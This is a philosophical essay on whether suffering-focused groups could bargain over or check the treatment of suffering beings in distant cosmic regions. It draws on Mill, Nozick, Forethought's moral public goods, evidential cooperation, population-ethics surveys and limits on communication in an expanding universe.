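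Sen objected that in Gibbard's scheme the personal right always gives way, never the wish to meddle. He added that the lewd man may have no way to make sure the prude reads the book, and that either man might refuse to trade because he believes in minding his own business. Chang replies that a person's right gives way only when he cares more about meddling than about the right. He thinks the problem of enforcement affects whether a trade is practical, but not whether it would be good. And if one man refuses on principle, the two don't both prefer the trade.

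These replies work well for two readers because the book affects nobody else. But suppose the lewd man also torments a prisoner in his cellar. Few people would consider this a private matter like the colour of his walls, and the prude would hardly be meddling if he objected.

### The freedom to leave

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick defended letting communities live by their own rules. He thought that people differ too much for any one way of life to suit them all. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people can found communities, try to attract members, and leave if they wish. A community can be strict, religious or communist, as long as its members are there voluntarily.

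He introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You can imagine any world with any inhabitants, but every rational creature in it can then imagine a different world and move there. A world is stable only if none of its inhabitants would rather live in another world they could imagine. If someone designed a world in which everybody served him, the others would soon leave.

Nozick also distinguishes utopians by how they treat people who disagree. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone into one kind of community, missionary utopians would try to persuade them, and existential utopians only want their own kind to exist somewhere. A suffering-focused group that argues its case fits into the framework as missionaries. If it uses force, people in other regions will call it imperialistic. That label seems fair if the group wants to abolish even minor pain, but less so if it wants only to stop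 torture and would leave people free to live in many different ways.

A divided cosmos has far more room for different communities than Earth does, though leaving one may be harder. If a region is the size of a galaxy, the next one could be about 2.5 million light-years away, as Andromeda is from us. A digital person could travel as a signal, but only if whoever controlled the transmitter let her.

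Many of the beings in question can't use the freedom to leave. Nozick's thought experiment gives it to rational creatures, and a calf can't compare its farm with other possible worlds. A digital mind might be able to, but the owner of the computer it runs on can refuse to copy it elsewhere or can build it without any wish to leave. Nozick saw a related problem with children, who need to know about life elsewhere but whose parents may prefer to keep it from them. Children usually grow up and can then leave, but an owner might delete a digital worker after a few hours.

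### Groups that value what contains the suffering

Some groups would lose more than their independence if outsiders ended the suffering in their region, because some of what they value involves suffering. Aldo Leopold, an American forester and conservationist, judged actions by whether they preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of living things. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott, who built on Leopold's work, argued in 1980 that if nature as a whole is good, then pain and death are good too. Someone who holds this view would object to stopping wolves from killing deer much as a religious believer would object to rewriting scripture.

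Classical utilitarians count suffering as bad, but they would still see the region from the earlier example, with 2,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, as a gain of 1,990. If a suffering-focused group insisted that the region stay empty, it would prevent the 10 units of suffering but also nearly everything that utilitarians hope for from space. By utilitarian standards, the group's own five empty regions waste 9,950 units, so if outsiders may interfere for moral reasons, utilitarians could insist on filling those regions with happy people. A rule against interference would protect the suffering-focused group from this demand.

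That is a good argument for a truce, but neither of these groups can easily appeal to Dworkin. An ecologist who wants wolves to go on killing deer in a forest she will never visit has a preference about what happens to others, and so does a utilitarian who wants billions of strangers to be happy. If external preferences don't count, then much of what these groups want to do with their regions doesn't count either. They can say instead that they own the land, but owning land doesn't usually give people the right to do whatever they like to those who live on it.

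### Whose claim is it?

The suffering-focused group can accept much of this and still object to what happens in region 40, because the main claim there belongs to the one who suffers. A robot in agony wants its own pain to stop, which is as personal a preference as anyone could have. A distant objector only voices that claim, and the robot would have just as much reason to object if she lost interest.

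The next table extends the example of the unpopular religion. The figures are again invented, and each covers every resident of region 40.

| Practice in region 40 | Benefit to residents | Outsiders' dislike | Suffering of captive minds | Balance of everything | Balance without outsiders' dislike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless religion | 50 | 99 | 0 | −49 | 50 |
| Painful robots | 50 | 99 | 80 | −129 | −30 |
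| Less painful robots | 50 | 99 | 30 | −79 | 20 |

Ignoring the outsiders' dislike protects the religion, as it should, but not the painful robots. The less painful robots come out slightly ahead if suffering counts the same as benefit, and behind if it counts more than about 1.7 times as much. So people can agree to ignore external preferences and still disagree about region 40 because they weigh suffering differently.

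John Stuart Mill's harm principle leads to a similar result. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that society may use power over a person against his will only "to prevent harm to others", and that his own good is not a sufficient reason. This protects a region's religion, its books and the colour of its walls, but not what it does to captives. Mill's concern extended to animals. In his *Principles of Political Economy* he wrote that the reasons for protecting children by law apply just as strongly to them.

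Mill came closest to defending a divided cosmos when he discussed the Mormons of Utah, whose polygamy he disliked. He didn't think outsiders should force them to give it up merely because it was "a scandal to persons some thousands of miles distant", provided that those who suffered under the custom had not asked other communities for help and that anyone dissatisfied was completely free to leave. Adults in region 40 might meet both conditions, and if they do, a distance of millions of light-years gives outsiders no better reason to interfere. But a calf will never ask for help, so the lack of a request doesn't show that it is content.

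Someone who speaks for those who can't speak may be wrong about what they feel. The owners of region 40 may say that they know their animals better than a stranger does, and sometimes they will be right. An objector therefore needs evidence about what the animals feel, however sincere she is. Even if her claim is sound, it may still be wrong to invade, since an invasion could hurt more beings than it saved.

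### Consenting adults, wild animals and willing machines

The case for leaving people alone is easiest to make for adults who choose pain, such as members of a religious order that values endurance. If they understand their choice and can stop, they have no complaint for an outsider to raise on their behalf, and they can fairly tell an absolute negative utilitarian not to interfere.

Consent is weaker when people cannot take it back. A man might agree to a ten-year ordeal and beg for it to end in the third year. The region could reply that he gave up his right to stop, just as the readers in Sen's example gave up theirs. Chang would let people waive such rights, but he assumes that their preferences are what Harsanyi called "true" preferences. These are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in a state of mind suited to rational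 choice. Few people know beforehand what three years of severe pain are like. An outsider could speak for the man in his third year by asking for a way out of every ordeal, without objecting to the ordeal itself.

A wild ecosystem is harder because nobody runs it. When a wolf kills a deer, there is no wrongdoer to restrain under the harm principle. The deer has a strong interest in escaping, but the wolf and her cubs will starve if it does, so an outsider can't speak for the animals as if they shared one interest. An outsider who rescues every deer also has to feed the wolves, and then keep the deer from multiplying until they starve. Taking every animal's interests seriously therefore leads to redesigning the whole system, which is what the ecologist fears.

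The region's claim to liberty is also weaker here, though. If outsiders could relieve the animals' suffering at their own expense, they would interfere with residents' lives only insofar as the residents wanted the suffering to continue. Much also depends on how the ecosystem got there. Settlers who brought wolves and deer to a lifeless planet can't say that nobody is responsible for what happens to the animals. If a forest was there before anyone arrived, the victims' claim gives people who know how to help a reason to do so, but it is less clear that the region's owners have done anything wrong.

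The last case is a digital worker whose makers designed it never to object. The case is easy if they only removed its ability to complain, since a gagged prisoner has the same claim as one who can shout. It is also fairly easy if the worker accepts its pain because its makers hid the alternatives from it. By Harsanyi's test, its true preference is what it would want if it knew about the alternatives.

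But perhaps the worker suffers, understands everything, and still sincerely says that it wants to go on. This may be impossible, since part of what makes agony terrible is wanting it to stop. If it is possible, anyone who asks region 40 to shut the machine down is contradicting the victim she claims to speak for. She can reply that the worker's makers gave it this wish because they profit from it. Its agreement is therefore evidence only that their design worked. The people in the religious order also owe many of their wishes to others, such as parents and teachers, but nobody built them to want this particular pain.

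The objector would have a stronger case if she made her request before the worker existed, because the worker would not yet have any wishes to override. A rule against building minds that both suffer and cannot want to refuse would require region 40 to choose a different design, but it would not stop any existing being from living as it wanted. The region's engineers would lose some freedom, but only freedom over somebody else's mind.

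### Is any preference private?

All this relies on a line between a person's own affairs and other people's. In *Are All Preferences Nosy?*, the philosopher Keith Graham (2000) doubts that we can draw this line by sorting preferences into nosy and private ones. He argues that an action's moral significance includes what had to happen to make it possible, as well as what follows from it, and that the same is true of preferences. People who want to exclude nosy preferences, he says, have to appeal partly to the consequences of acting on them, but then some of the features that make those preferences objectionable will turn up in every other preference too.

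Graham later defended the underlying idea in his book *Practical Reasoning in a Social World*. He argues that everything a person does has causal implications for other people's lives. He thinks this holds even for someone who moves a finger when he is alone, because he wouldn't exist without his parents. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it somewhat paradoxical to call that an implication for other people, and it does stretch the meaning of "implication".

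The idea has more force in region 40. A man there who wants a steak can get it only if someone raises and kills a cow, even though his preference seems private because he isn't trying to tell anybody how to live. A family that wants a cheap household robot may likewise depend on a painful training method. If outsiders' wishes are nosy because they affect people in region 40, then the man's wish for a steak is nosy too, because it affects the cow.

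Some preferences are still nosier than others. Moving a finger doesn't harm one's parents now, while eating a steak requires killing a cow. A suffering-focused group would also be mistaken to conclude that nothing is private, because other groups could then make demands about its five regions too. A more defensible line depends on who is harmed. A region may do as it likes where the harm falls on people who accept it and could leave, but it must justify itself to others where the harm falls on beings who can do neither. Graham's argument is a much bigger problem for a line based only on what a preference is about, as Dworkin's was, than for one based on what happens to the victims.

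### California's pork law

Voters on Earth have sometimes acted on concerns about animals elsewhere without governing anyone else. In 2018, about 63% of California's voters passed Proposition 12, which bars the sale in California of pork from any farm, in any state, that doesn't give breeding sows enough room to turn around (Los Angeles Times, *China-backed Big Pork wants to override 63% of California voters*, 2026). Pork producers sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Congress may still override it. In April 2026 the House of Representatives voted 224 to 200 for a farm bill that would stop states from imposing housing standards on livestock raised elsewhere (Straight Arrow News, *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power*, 2026). The Senate Agriculture Committee left that provision out of its version, and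 by late November the two chambers had not agreed on a bill (IBTimes UK, *'I Could Lose My Market'*, 2026). California regulated only what people could sell within its borders, but the law affected farmers elsewhere because they wanted Californian customers. One Missouri farmer gets about 5% more for hogs he sells there. A suffering-focused group could similarly ban imports of meat from region 40, but region 40 would lose nothing from the ban if the two regions never traded.

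## How much would other groups give up to reduce suffering?

A group that sells nothing to its neighbours might still reduce the suffering in its own region if it had to give up little to do so. People who would bargain over a division and people who would refuse one often disagree about how much groups would have to give up to reduce suffering. If most suffering in space is a by-product, a group with five regions might be able to prevent most of it. But if other groups want the suffering itself, even a much richer group might not be able to offer them enough to stop.

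### The hopeful case

Forethought argues that digital minds could fare well even if most people cared little about them. If improving their welfare takes few enough resources, the minority who do care can bargain for it.

Some owners would reduce suffering without being asked if they had to give up very little happiness. In the earlier region with 2,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, a classical utilitarian would sacrifice up to 10 units of happiness, or 0.5%, to eliminate all the suffering. For an 80% cut, he would sacrifice at most 0.4%. The reform in the trading example required giving up 2%, so he would refuse it unless he got something in return, such as territory.

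A pessimist might worry that groups who care about welfare will lose the race for territory to groups who don't. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Carl Shulman (2012) imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible.

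The Locusts and the Eudaimonians would both send out probes that build copies of themselves at each stop. Each probe would need an artificial intelligence, star charts and a vast amount of technical knowledge. The Eudaimonians' probes would also carry an instruction to produce happy lives eventually. This might add one part in a billion to the data, which is probably a tiny part of the probe's mass. Shulman suggests that the instruction might slow the probe by a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind once the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years. Chance differences, such as the distances between stars, would matter far more.

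The Eudaimonians can also delay all spending on welfare until their probes have reached the most distant galaxies they can. In endless space, a disadvantage of even a trillionth would eventually be decisive, because the Locusts would surround the Eudaimonians. But the expansion of the universe limits both sides to galaxies within a few billion light-years. Error-correcting codes would keep the probes' instructions from changing as they copied themselves. One commenter objected that the plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control, and another replied that programming a probe to be patient is easier than finding a patient human.

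An instruction to avoid suffering would presumably take up no more room than one to create happiness. But Shulman's figures cover only the journey. Once settled, a region that avoids suffering may still have to use slower algorithms or do without some experiments, and nobody knows how much it would lose as a result.

In the post's comments, a sceptic suggested that the probes might be sentient, so that running out of energy would feel like starving. He also feared that rich people's private utopias would contain simulated animals and game characters in real pain. The reply was that a probe consists mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation, and that "perfect actor" programs could enjoy pretending to be in pain. People might also pay for extra happiness elsewhere to make up for any suffering they caused, as some now buy carbon offsets. The sceptic conceded that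 he had probably been somewhat too pessimistic.

These offsets would satisfy a classical utilitarian, but not someone with a lexical threshold view if the game involved real agony.

Experience on Earth also gives reason to doubt that other groups would reduce suffering, since even a very cheap reform may not happen if no one insists on it. Forethought points out that factory farming did not exist in 1900. It grew while people were becoming much richer and could better afford to avoid it. Tomasik expects the same of suffering subroutines, and warns in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that "profit and power may take precedence over pity".

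### Hybrid goods

Bargaining is harder when every group always wants more matter and has its own best use for it. Forethought's February 2026 essay *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines two owners with a galaxy each. One cares about pleasure and the other about freedom, and both have values that are linear in resources. If they don't cooperate, one gets a galaxy's worth of pleasure and the other gets a galaxy's worth of freedom.

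They could instead fill both galaxies with a hybrid good, which serves both sets of values at once. Here that might be a society whose members are very happy and very free. Suppose a hybrid galaxy gives each owner a fraction h of the value he would get from a galaxy designed only for him. With two such galaxies he gets 2h instead of 1, so he gains only if h is more than a half. Even a perfect hybrid would only double what he has. A hundredfold gain would require at least 100 owners and something close to ideal by all their standards, which probably doesn't exist.

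People with similar values may find it hardest to agree. Forethought describes two people who both care most about worship, but of different gods. Nobody can worship both at once, so each would probably gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than from a deal with the other.

Preventing suffering combines unusually well with other aims because it doesn't require anybody to build anything. A galaxy of happy people who never suffer is perfect by an absolute negative utilitarian's standards, and it might be 98% as good as possible for the total utilitarian who owns it. The limit of a doubling doesn't apply to the negative utilitarian, because it holds only when both sides start with something of positive value, and her own territory has none for her.

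The combination fails if an owner's ideal includes the suffering. A deep ecologist might think a wilderness without pain is worth a tenth of a real one. She would lose 90% of what she values by accepting it, even if her values were not linear. A suffering-focused group therefore needs to know both how much territory each owner wants and how much of their ideal would be left without the suffering.

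### A million owners

Another kind of trade can produce much larger gains. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill his galaxy with simulations of himself or with "consensium", meaning whatever all the owners value, perhaps civilisations of flourishing people. He values a galaxy of his own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and places almost no value on other people's simulations.

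If a galaxy of consensium is worth 1 to each owner, the possible results for one of them are as follows.

| What the owners do | Value of his own simulations | Value of all consensium | His total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone makes simulations | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Everyone makes consensium | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| He makes simulations, all others make consensium | 1,000 | 999,999 | 1,000,999 |
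| He makes consensium, all others make simulations | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When every owner switches to consensium, each loses something worth 1,000 to him and gets a million galaxies worth 1 each. He is a thousand times better off by his own standards, even though he cares little about consensium. If N owners each value their private good r times as much as the shared one, switching multiplies the value each one gets by N/r. They are all better off if N is greater than r, so when r is 1,000, a thousand owners would neither gain nor lose.

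Consensium is a moral public good, meaning that many people want it to exist for moral reasons and all of them benefit no matter who provides it. Milton Friedman described this idea in 1962, when he said that poverty distressed him and that he benefited equally from its relief whether he or somebody else paid for it.

Forethought also gives a more detailed model, in which ten billion people have $10,000 each. If x is what a person spends on basic goods, y what she spends on her private projects and g what everyone together spends on consensium, then the rates at which she values another dollar of each correspond to

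U = √x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g

Without coordination, she spends $400 on basic goods, the point at which another dollar of them is worth only 0.025 to her, and puts the other $9,600 into private projects. If everybody agrees to match her, each dollar she gives to consensium brings in ten billion dollars, which are together worth 0.05 to her. She then spends only $100 on basic goods and gives the remaining $9,900 to consensium. The share of wealth that goes to the common aim rises from nothing to 99%, even though nobody has become less selfish.

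### Could preventing suffering be such a good?

Preventing suffering fits the definition of a moral public good well. Anyone who cares about suffering benefits when it is prevented, whether or not they contribute, and Forethought gives an end to factory farming as an example. Preventing suffering could also use far fewer resources than consensium, which takes up whole galaxies.

Suppose that each of the million owners values his galaxy at 1,000, and that preventing suffering there would reduce that value by 2%, or 20. Acting alone, he would do it only if he valued preventing the suffering in his own galaxy at 20 or more. Under a joint agreement, he gives up the same 20 but suffering is prevented in all million galaxies, so he gains if he values this at more than 0.00002 per galaxy. Unlike the trade in territory, a joint agreement works only if the owners care at least slightly about suffering,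 but it doesn't require a suffering-focused group to give up any territory.

However, people may prefer to coordinate on something else. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist can join a billion compatriots to fund what benefits the nation, or ten billion people to fund consensium. He values the national project a hundred times as much per unit of resources, so he prefers it even though the group is a tenth of the size. Preventing suffering has an advantage, because the nationalists could make it a condition of their own project.

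Forethought warns that coordination is only as good as the aim people share. They might agree on sadism, or on nothingness, which has no value. They might punish wrongdoers excessively, or leave large parts of space as nature preserves, which Forethought assigns zero value in this example. It would prefer that these people spent the resources on themselves.

A suffering-focused reader would judge some of these aims differently. She would consider nature preserves full of starving animals far worse than zero, while an absolute negative utilitarian would think that no future could be better than nothingness. The suffering-focused reader might even object to consensium. If flourishing civilisations with 10 units of suffering per galaxy replaced contented simulations in a million galaxies, nearly everybody would celebrate, but suffering would increase by 10 million units.

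### Free riders and fixed budgets

The table of the million owners also shows why they might never switch. If everybody else makes consensium, an owner is better off by 999 if he keeps making simulations. With the less demanding reform, an owner who doesn't take part gains 20 and loses only the reform of his own galaxy, which may be worth 0.00002 to him.

Governments usually solve this problem by taxing everyone. Forethought would therefore like power to be spread among many people, so that each gains more from joint projects, under a government that can tax them to fund the projects they vote for. It considers social norms less promising, because social pressure mostly works in communities of hundreds or thousands. It was at first hopeful about voluntary contracts but found the problem surprisingly hard to solve with them. Owners might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared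 good, so that they had no reason to contribute.

This is awkward for proposals to divide the cosmos. Forethought warns against futures in which individuals completely control their own resources, or in which millions of independent states cannot be compelled to contribute. A plain territorial division comes very close to that. If suffering-focused people hope to benefit from a concern that everyone shares a little, they should want the founding treaty to include a tax or a common rule, because once every region is sovereign, each can leave it to others to contribute.

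A common rule would help only if people give more to moral aims when their contributions achieve more, and Forethought is quite unsure whether they do. Some people may give a fixed fraction of their resources regardless. Today's donors seem to behave like this, since they rarely give more when they learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought. Coordination would make such people's contributions to the shared good more effective, but it wouldn't lead them to contribute more.

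Other groups might still give enough to pay for reforms that reduce suffering. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. At a 5% return, their wealth would earn $800 billion a year, so they give away roughly 6% of that income. If regions gave away the same share of their income, they could pay for a reform that cost 2%, though it would have to compete with every other good cause.

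With other preferences, a single ruler might do more for the shared good than many owners. Suppose nobody has any private use for more than one galaxy. One person who owned a million galaxies would have 999,999 to spare, while a million people who owned one each and didn't coordinate would have none. Coordination would help in that case. Forethought found that coordination never reduced spending on shared goods under the preferences it checked, but that spreading power more widely sometimes did.

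A moral public good needs people who disagree about most things but agree a little about one. Without that small agreement they would have no shared good to contribute to, and they would have no need to trade if they all had the same values.

### Cooperation without contact

The free-rider problem might disappear if agents cooperated because their decisions were correlated. Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, explains the idea with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. Answering C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while answering D gives the player $5. Each player gets $5 if everyone answers D and $38 if everyone answers C.

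A player gets $5 more by choosing D, whatever the others do. But Hofstadter also says in the letter that he chose the players because they reason alike, so a player who answers C has some reason to expect that the others will too. Suppose her answering C raises the probability that any given other player does by p. Then C brings her 19 × $2 × p on average and costs her $5, so she should choose it if p is more than 5/38, or about 13%. With a million other players, p would need to be only 0.00025%.

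The universe may be large enough to contain vast numbers of agents who reason as we do but are too far away to contact. Oesterheld argues that someone who cares about what happens in distant places can still cooperate with them. If she takes their values into account, she can expect that more of them will do the same for hers. She can't expect to benefit without contributing, because her refusal would be evidence that the others refuse too. Other authors now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The argument would apply even to a dictator who had nobody on Earth to bargain with.

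In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering but lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can either do 1 more unit of good by her own standards or create a happy society that makes interesting art, which does 100 units of good by the standards of distant agents. Elsewhere, an agent who loves art lives in a world full of it, but that world also has wars, loneliness and blood sports that she could easily reduce. If the two agents reason alike and each helps the other, both gain much more than they give up.

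Suffering reducers could therefore hope for less suffering in places no treaty will ever reach. In return, they would have to spend some of their own resources on things they don't value. An absolute negative utilitarian with five regions might fill them with happy people instead of leaving them empty, which by her standards is no worse if she can be sure none of them will suffer. She would also have to avoid obstructing other people's projects when doing so would reduce suffering only very slightly.

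Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, tries to turn this into rules people could follow. A simple one is to help other value systems considerably when doing so requires little sacrifice, and not to hurt them for small gains. He notes that this rule makes sense even for people who reject the theory. In his ideal version, agents would choose rules that give every value system an equal gain, so value systems that are hard to help would get extra weight.

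Gloor worries that rough shortcuts would favour popular causes. He describes two invented groups, the Straightforwardists, who want what most others want, and the Complicatedists, who don't. If everybody works on whatever helps the most value systems, the Complicatedists may gain nothing and could even lose. Suffering-focused people could be in that position. Many value systems would benefit from a bigger civilisation, but its effect on suffering depends on what that civilisation does.

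The returns might also be indirect. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a person should help whoever she can help most, and expect help from whoever is best placed to give it. If she helps art lovers, she shouldn't expect the art lovers in particular to help her.

Gloor and Forethought also seem to disagree about how much there is to gain. Forethought suggests that a dollar moved from private simulations to consensium could correspond to more than 10^30 dollars' worth across all correlated agents. Gloor says the gains don't come from large numbers, because each additional value system takes a share of everyone's attention. Both can be right about different cases. A thousand value systems with separate aims have to share the agents' efforts, but if they all include reducing suffering, every agent's effort to reduce it counts for all of them.

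All this depends on a disputed theory of rational choice. A causal decision theorist counts only what her choice brings about. Since her answer to Hofstadter's letter can't affect the other 19, she answers D. An evidential decision theorist also counts what she can infer about the others from her choice. Oesterheld replies to the causal view by imagining that the other players are exact copies of you. It is then hard to believe that they will answer C while you answer D.

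But strangers in distant galaxies are not exact copies. Gloor warns that small differences can break the correlation, for example if you adopt a rule because you suspect it will favour your side. He calls his proposals highly speculative and says it is far from clear that the idea gives any practical guidance. An infinite universe may also already contain infinite happiness and suffering, in which case it isn't obvious how anyone's choice could change the total. That problem affects most theories that add up value everywhere, including many that suffering reducers already hold.

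### What people think about suffering and happiness

The public-goods argument requires many people to care at least a little about suffering. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (*Population ethical intuitions*, 2022) ran nine experiments in which a total of 5,776 lay people judged imaginary populations of happy and unhappy people.

They introduce the subject with a world of 1 billion happy and 1.5 billion unhappy people. Forty years later it has 3 billion happy and 2 billion unhappy people. Anyone who weighs the two kinds of life equally will say the world has improved, while a strict negative utilitarian will say it has become worse. With 2 billion more happy lives and half a billion more unhappy ones, the change is for the worse only if an unhappy life counts more than four times as much as a happy one.

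On average, the participants thought that a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. They also thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones, so they considered a happy planet better than an empty one. In *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the Center for Reducing Suffering says that people give somewhat more weight to suffering than to happiness. It argues that this is enough to support a priority on preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings.

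Other answers were less helpful to suffering reducers. Participants cared about a population's average happiness as well as its total. Some thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. Participants preferred the population with the better total more strongly when the researchers prompted them to reflect. The study also found that people think adding a happy person is as good as adding an equally unhappy person is bad. Stijn Bruers, one of the evaluators in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has only weak confidence in this finding. He expects the answers to depend on which other populations people can choose from, and perhaps on how much they reflect.

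Caviola and colleagues also describe two earlier studies. In a pilot study by the psychologists Rozin and Royzman, 14 people imagined a button that would cause somebody a minute of intense pain and give somebody else ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. All of them refused to press it. The smallest amount of pleasure anyone said would be enough was 800 minutes. When the button would instead give a minute of pleasure to each of several people, all but one said no number of people would be enough. These answers fit a lexical threshold view well, but the sample was tiny. People may also refuse to press a button because they don't want to hurt anyone themselves, even if they think the result would be good.

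The economist Dean Spears asked people about a couple who are deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought that the child's possible life full of suffering and possible life full of happiness were both morally relevant. Only 15% thought that the possible suffering was relevant but the possible happiness was not.

Researchers could measure the weight people give to suffering more directly by describing a utopia in which 100 people suffer extremely, and asking how many others would have to flourish there to make it worth creating. Someone who answers 10,000 counts each victim about a hundred times as heavily as each flourishing person, and someone who says no number is enough has something like a lexical view. The answers would depend on the kind of suffering described and how the question is worded. Researchers would also have to separate these answers from people's forecasts,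 since someone can dread the future because she gives suffering great weight or because she expects a lot of it.

These studies suggest that the public is much closer to a mildly weighted view than to negative utilitarianism. People with that view would probably not leave space empty to avoid suffering, but they might accept a 2% loss to prevent most of it, especially if others did too. Participants in the main experiments judged which human populations were better, and didn't have to give anything up. People might care much less about mice or digital workers.

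### A region that wants the suffering

Some people want others to suffer. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11–14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people. If people sorted themselves by opinion into 100 equal regions, those who agreed would fill 11 to 14 of them. Agreeing with a statement is much easier than building a hell, so probably fewer people would actually do it.

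Owners like these would give up very little in exchange for more territory. Suppose an owner's values are linear in resources and a fraction c of what he values in each region depends on the suffering. If he accepts k extra regions in return for giving up the suffering both there and in his original region, he has (1 + k)(1 − c) instead of 1, so he gains only if k is more than c/(1 − c).

| Share of his values that depends on suffering | Extra regions needed to compensate him |
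|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 83% | 5 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 100% | no amount is enough |

A suffering-focused group with five regions could compensate one owner who got up to about 83% of their value from suffering, but at that limit it would have nothing left for anyone else.

The mechanism that might prevent suffering could also be used to cause it. If 12% of the million owners wanted hell, those 120,000 could agree to build it together. Each would gain from the agreement if he valued a galaxy of punishment more than 1/120,000 as much as a galaxy of his own simulations. The other 880,000 might want to offer them resources to stop, but would first have to solve their own free-rider problem.

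A commenter on the essay contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but don't want to inflict endless suffering on anyone. Conquerors would in principle be open to compromise. Althaus, one of the researchers behind the population experiments, expects future disagreements to be more about people's ultimate values than about practical policies. He fears that with fanatics this could leave no room for change or trade.

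Some believers in punishment aren't fanatics in this sense. Somebody who thinks a murderer deserves ten years of pain must also think an eleventh year is unjust, so he could accept limits on how long and intense punishment can be without giving up anything he values. He might also agree to strict standards of proof, because he thinks punishing the innocent is wrong. But a believer in eternal hell would lose nearly everything he wants under the same limits, and a sadist doesn't care whether his victims are guilty.

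## Could agreements about distant regions be checked and kept?

Someone who only wants a region of her own has little reason to care how other regions treat their robots or prisoners. She can see what happens on her own land, and she only needs her neighbours to promise to stay out, which she can check at the border. A suffering-focused group that has traded its land for its neighbours' good conduct is in a weaker position, because that conduct takes place inside the neighbours' borders, where it is harder to check.

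In the 100-region example, the group gives up its five empty regions and the total falls from 950 units of suffering to 200. If the buyers then go back to their old methods everywhere, including on the new land, the total rises to 1,000, and the group would have done slightly better not to trade. Let q be the share of the promised reduction that really happens. The trade is worthwhile if

1,000 − 800q < 950

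which means that q must be above 1/16, or about 6%. So the group can accept a large risk that its neighbours will cheat, provided that cheats do nothing worse on the new land than they did on the old. But q covers a region's whole history. A treaty that a region honours for a million years and then drops is worth almost nothing if the region lasts a trillion.

### How often could regions talk?

Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies, 110 million light-years across, that includes the Milky Way. Representatives from the edge, transmitted as digital copies, would take 55 million years to reach the congress, and its decisions would take just as long to get back. Tomasik supposes that the members have 10^12 years before dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe, carries them too far apart. He rounds the length of a session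 to 10^8 years, which allows 10,000 sessions. Galaxies could fit in more by sending new representatives before the old ones came home, though each exchange would then carry less new information. He mentions that expansion might lower the number of sessions but doesn't calculate by how much.

The expansion of the universe greatly reduces the number of rounds of messages that distant regions can exchange. According to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gravity binds the Milky Way only to the other 54 galaxies of the Local Group. All other galaxies will recede, and after about 150 billion years light will no longer be able to cross from the Local Group to its nearest neighbour. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why we see no aliens, puts the final separation from the Virgo Supercluster at about 100 billion years. Even 150 billion years would leave time for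 only about 1,360 rounds of 110 million years each, and the rounds would get longer as the galaxies moved apart.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, accounts for both effects by treating the distance that light can still cover as a budget. A signal that leaves today can reach galaxies up to 16.6 billion light-years away, measured by their present distances, and never any further. Every trip uses up part of the budget. If settlers travel a distance R at a speed v, given as a fraction of the speed of light, the number of one-way messages that their colony and its home galaxy can then exchange is

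n = (16.6 billion light-years)/R − 1/v

The first term is about 302 for a distance of 55 million light-years. A ship travelling at half the speed of light counts as two messages, which leaves 300 messages, or 150 rounds. Tomasik's figure is therefore more than sixty times too high.

| Contact | Distance in light-years | One-way messages |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way and NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group | 6 million | about 2,770 |
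| Milky Way and the IC 342 group of galaxies | 11 million | about 1,510 |
| Edge and centre of the Virgo Supercluster | 55 million | about 300 |
| Milky Way and the Perseus–Pisces supercluster | 230 million | about 70 |
| Milky Way and a colony settled at half the speed of light | 5 billion | 1 |

The colony in the last row could report home once but would never receive an answer, and many others could not report at all. Olson calculates that if settlers travel at close to the speed of light, those in seven eighths of the space they eventually occupy will never be able to send a message home. At half the speed of light, his formula gives about 70%. If the 100 regions were equal parts of that space, settlers in about 70 of them could never tell Earth whether they had kept a promise. Their neighbours could check on them more easily, since Ord expects hundreds of round trips between nearby groups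 of galaxies before they lose contact.

Better telescopes would not solve this. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already passed beyond our horizon, so we see their old light but will never see them as they are today. Ord explains that such a galaxy appears to slow down and fade as it approaches the moment when contact ends, but never appears to reach it, so an observer sees only its history before that moment. Inhabitants who knew the date could keep an agreement until then and break it afterwards without being observed.

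These limits depend on the standard cosmological model, in which expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that the model isn't settled science and that the limits may not hold if it's wrong. The limits also don't apply within a galaxy, which gravity holds together. Tomasik estimates that a congress for the Milky Way could meet every 100,000 years.

### Inspectors

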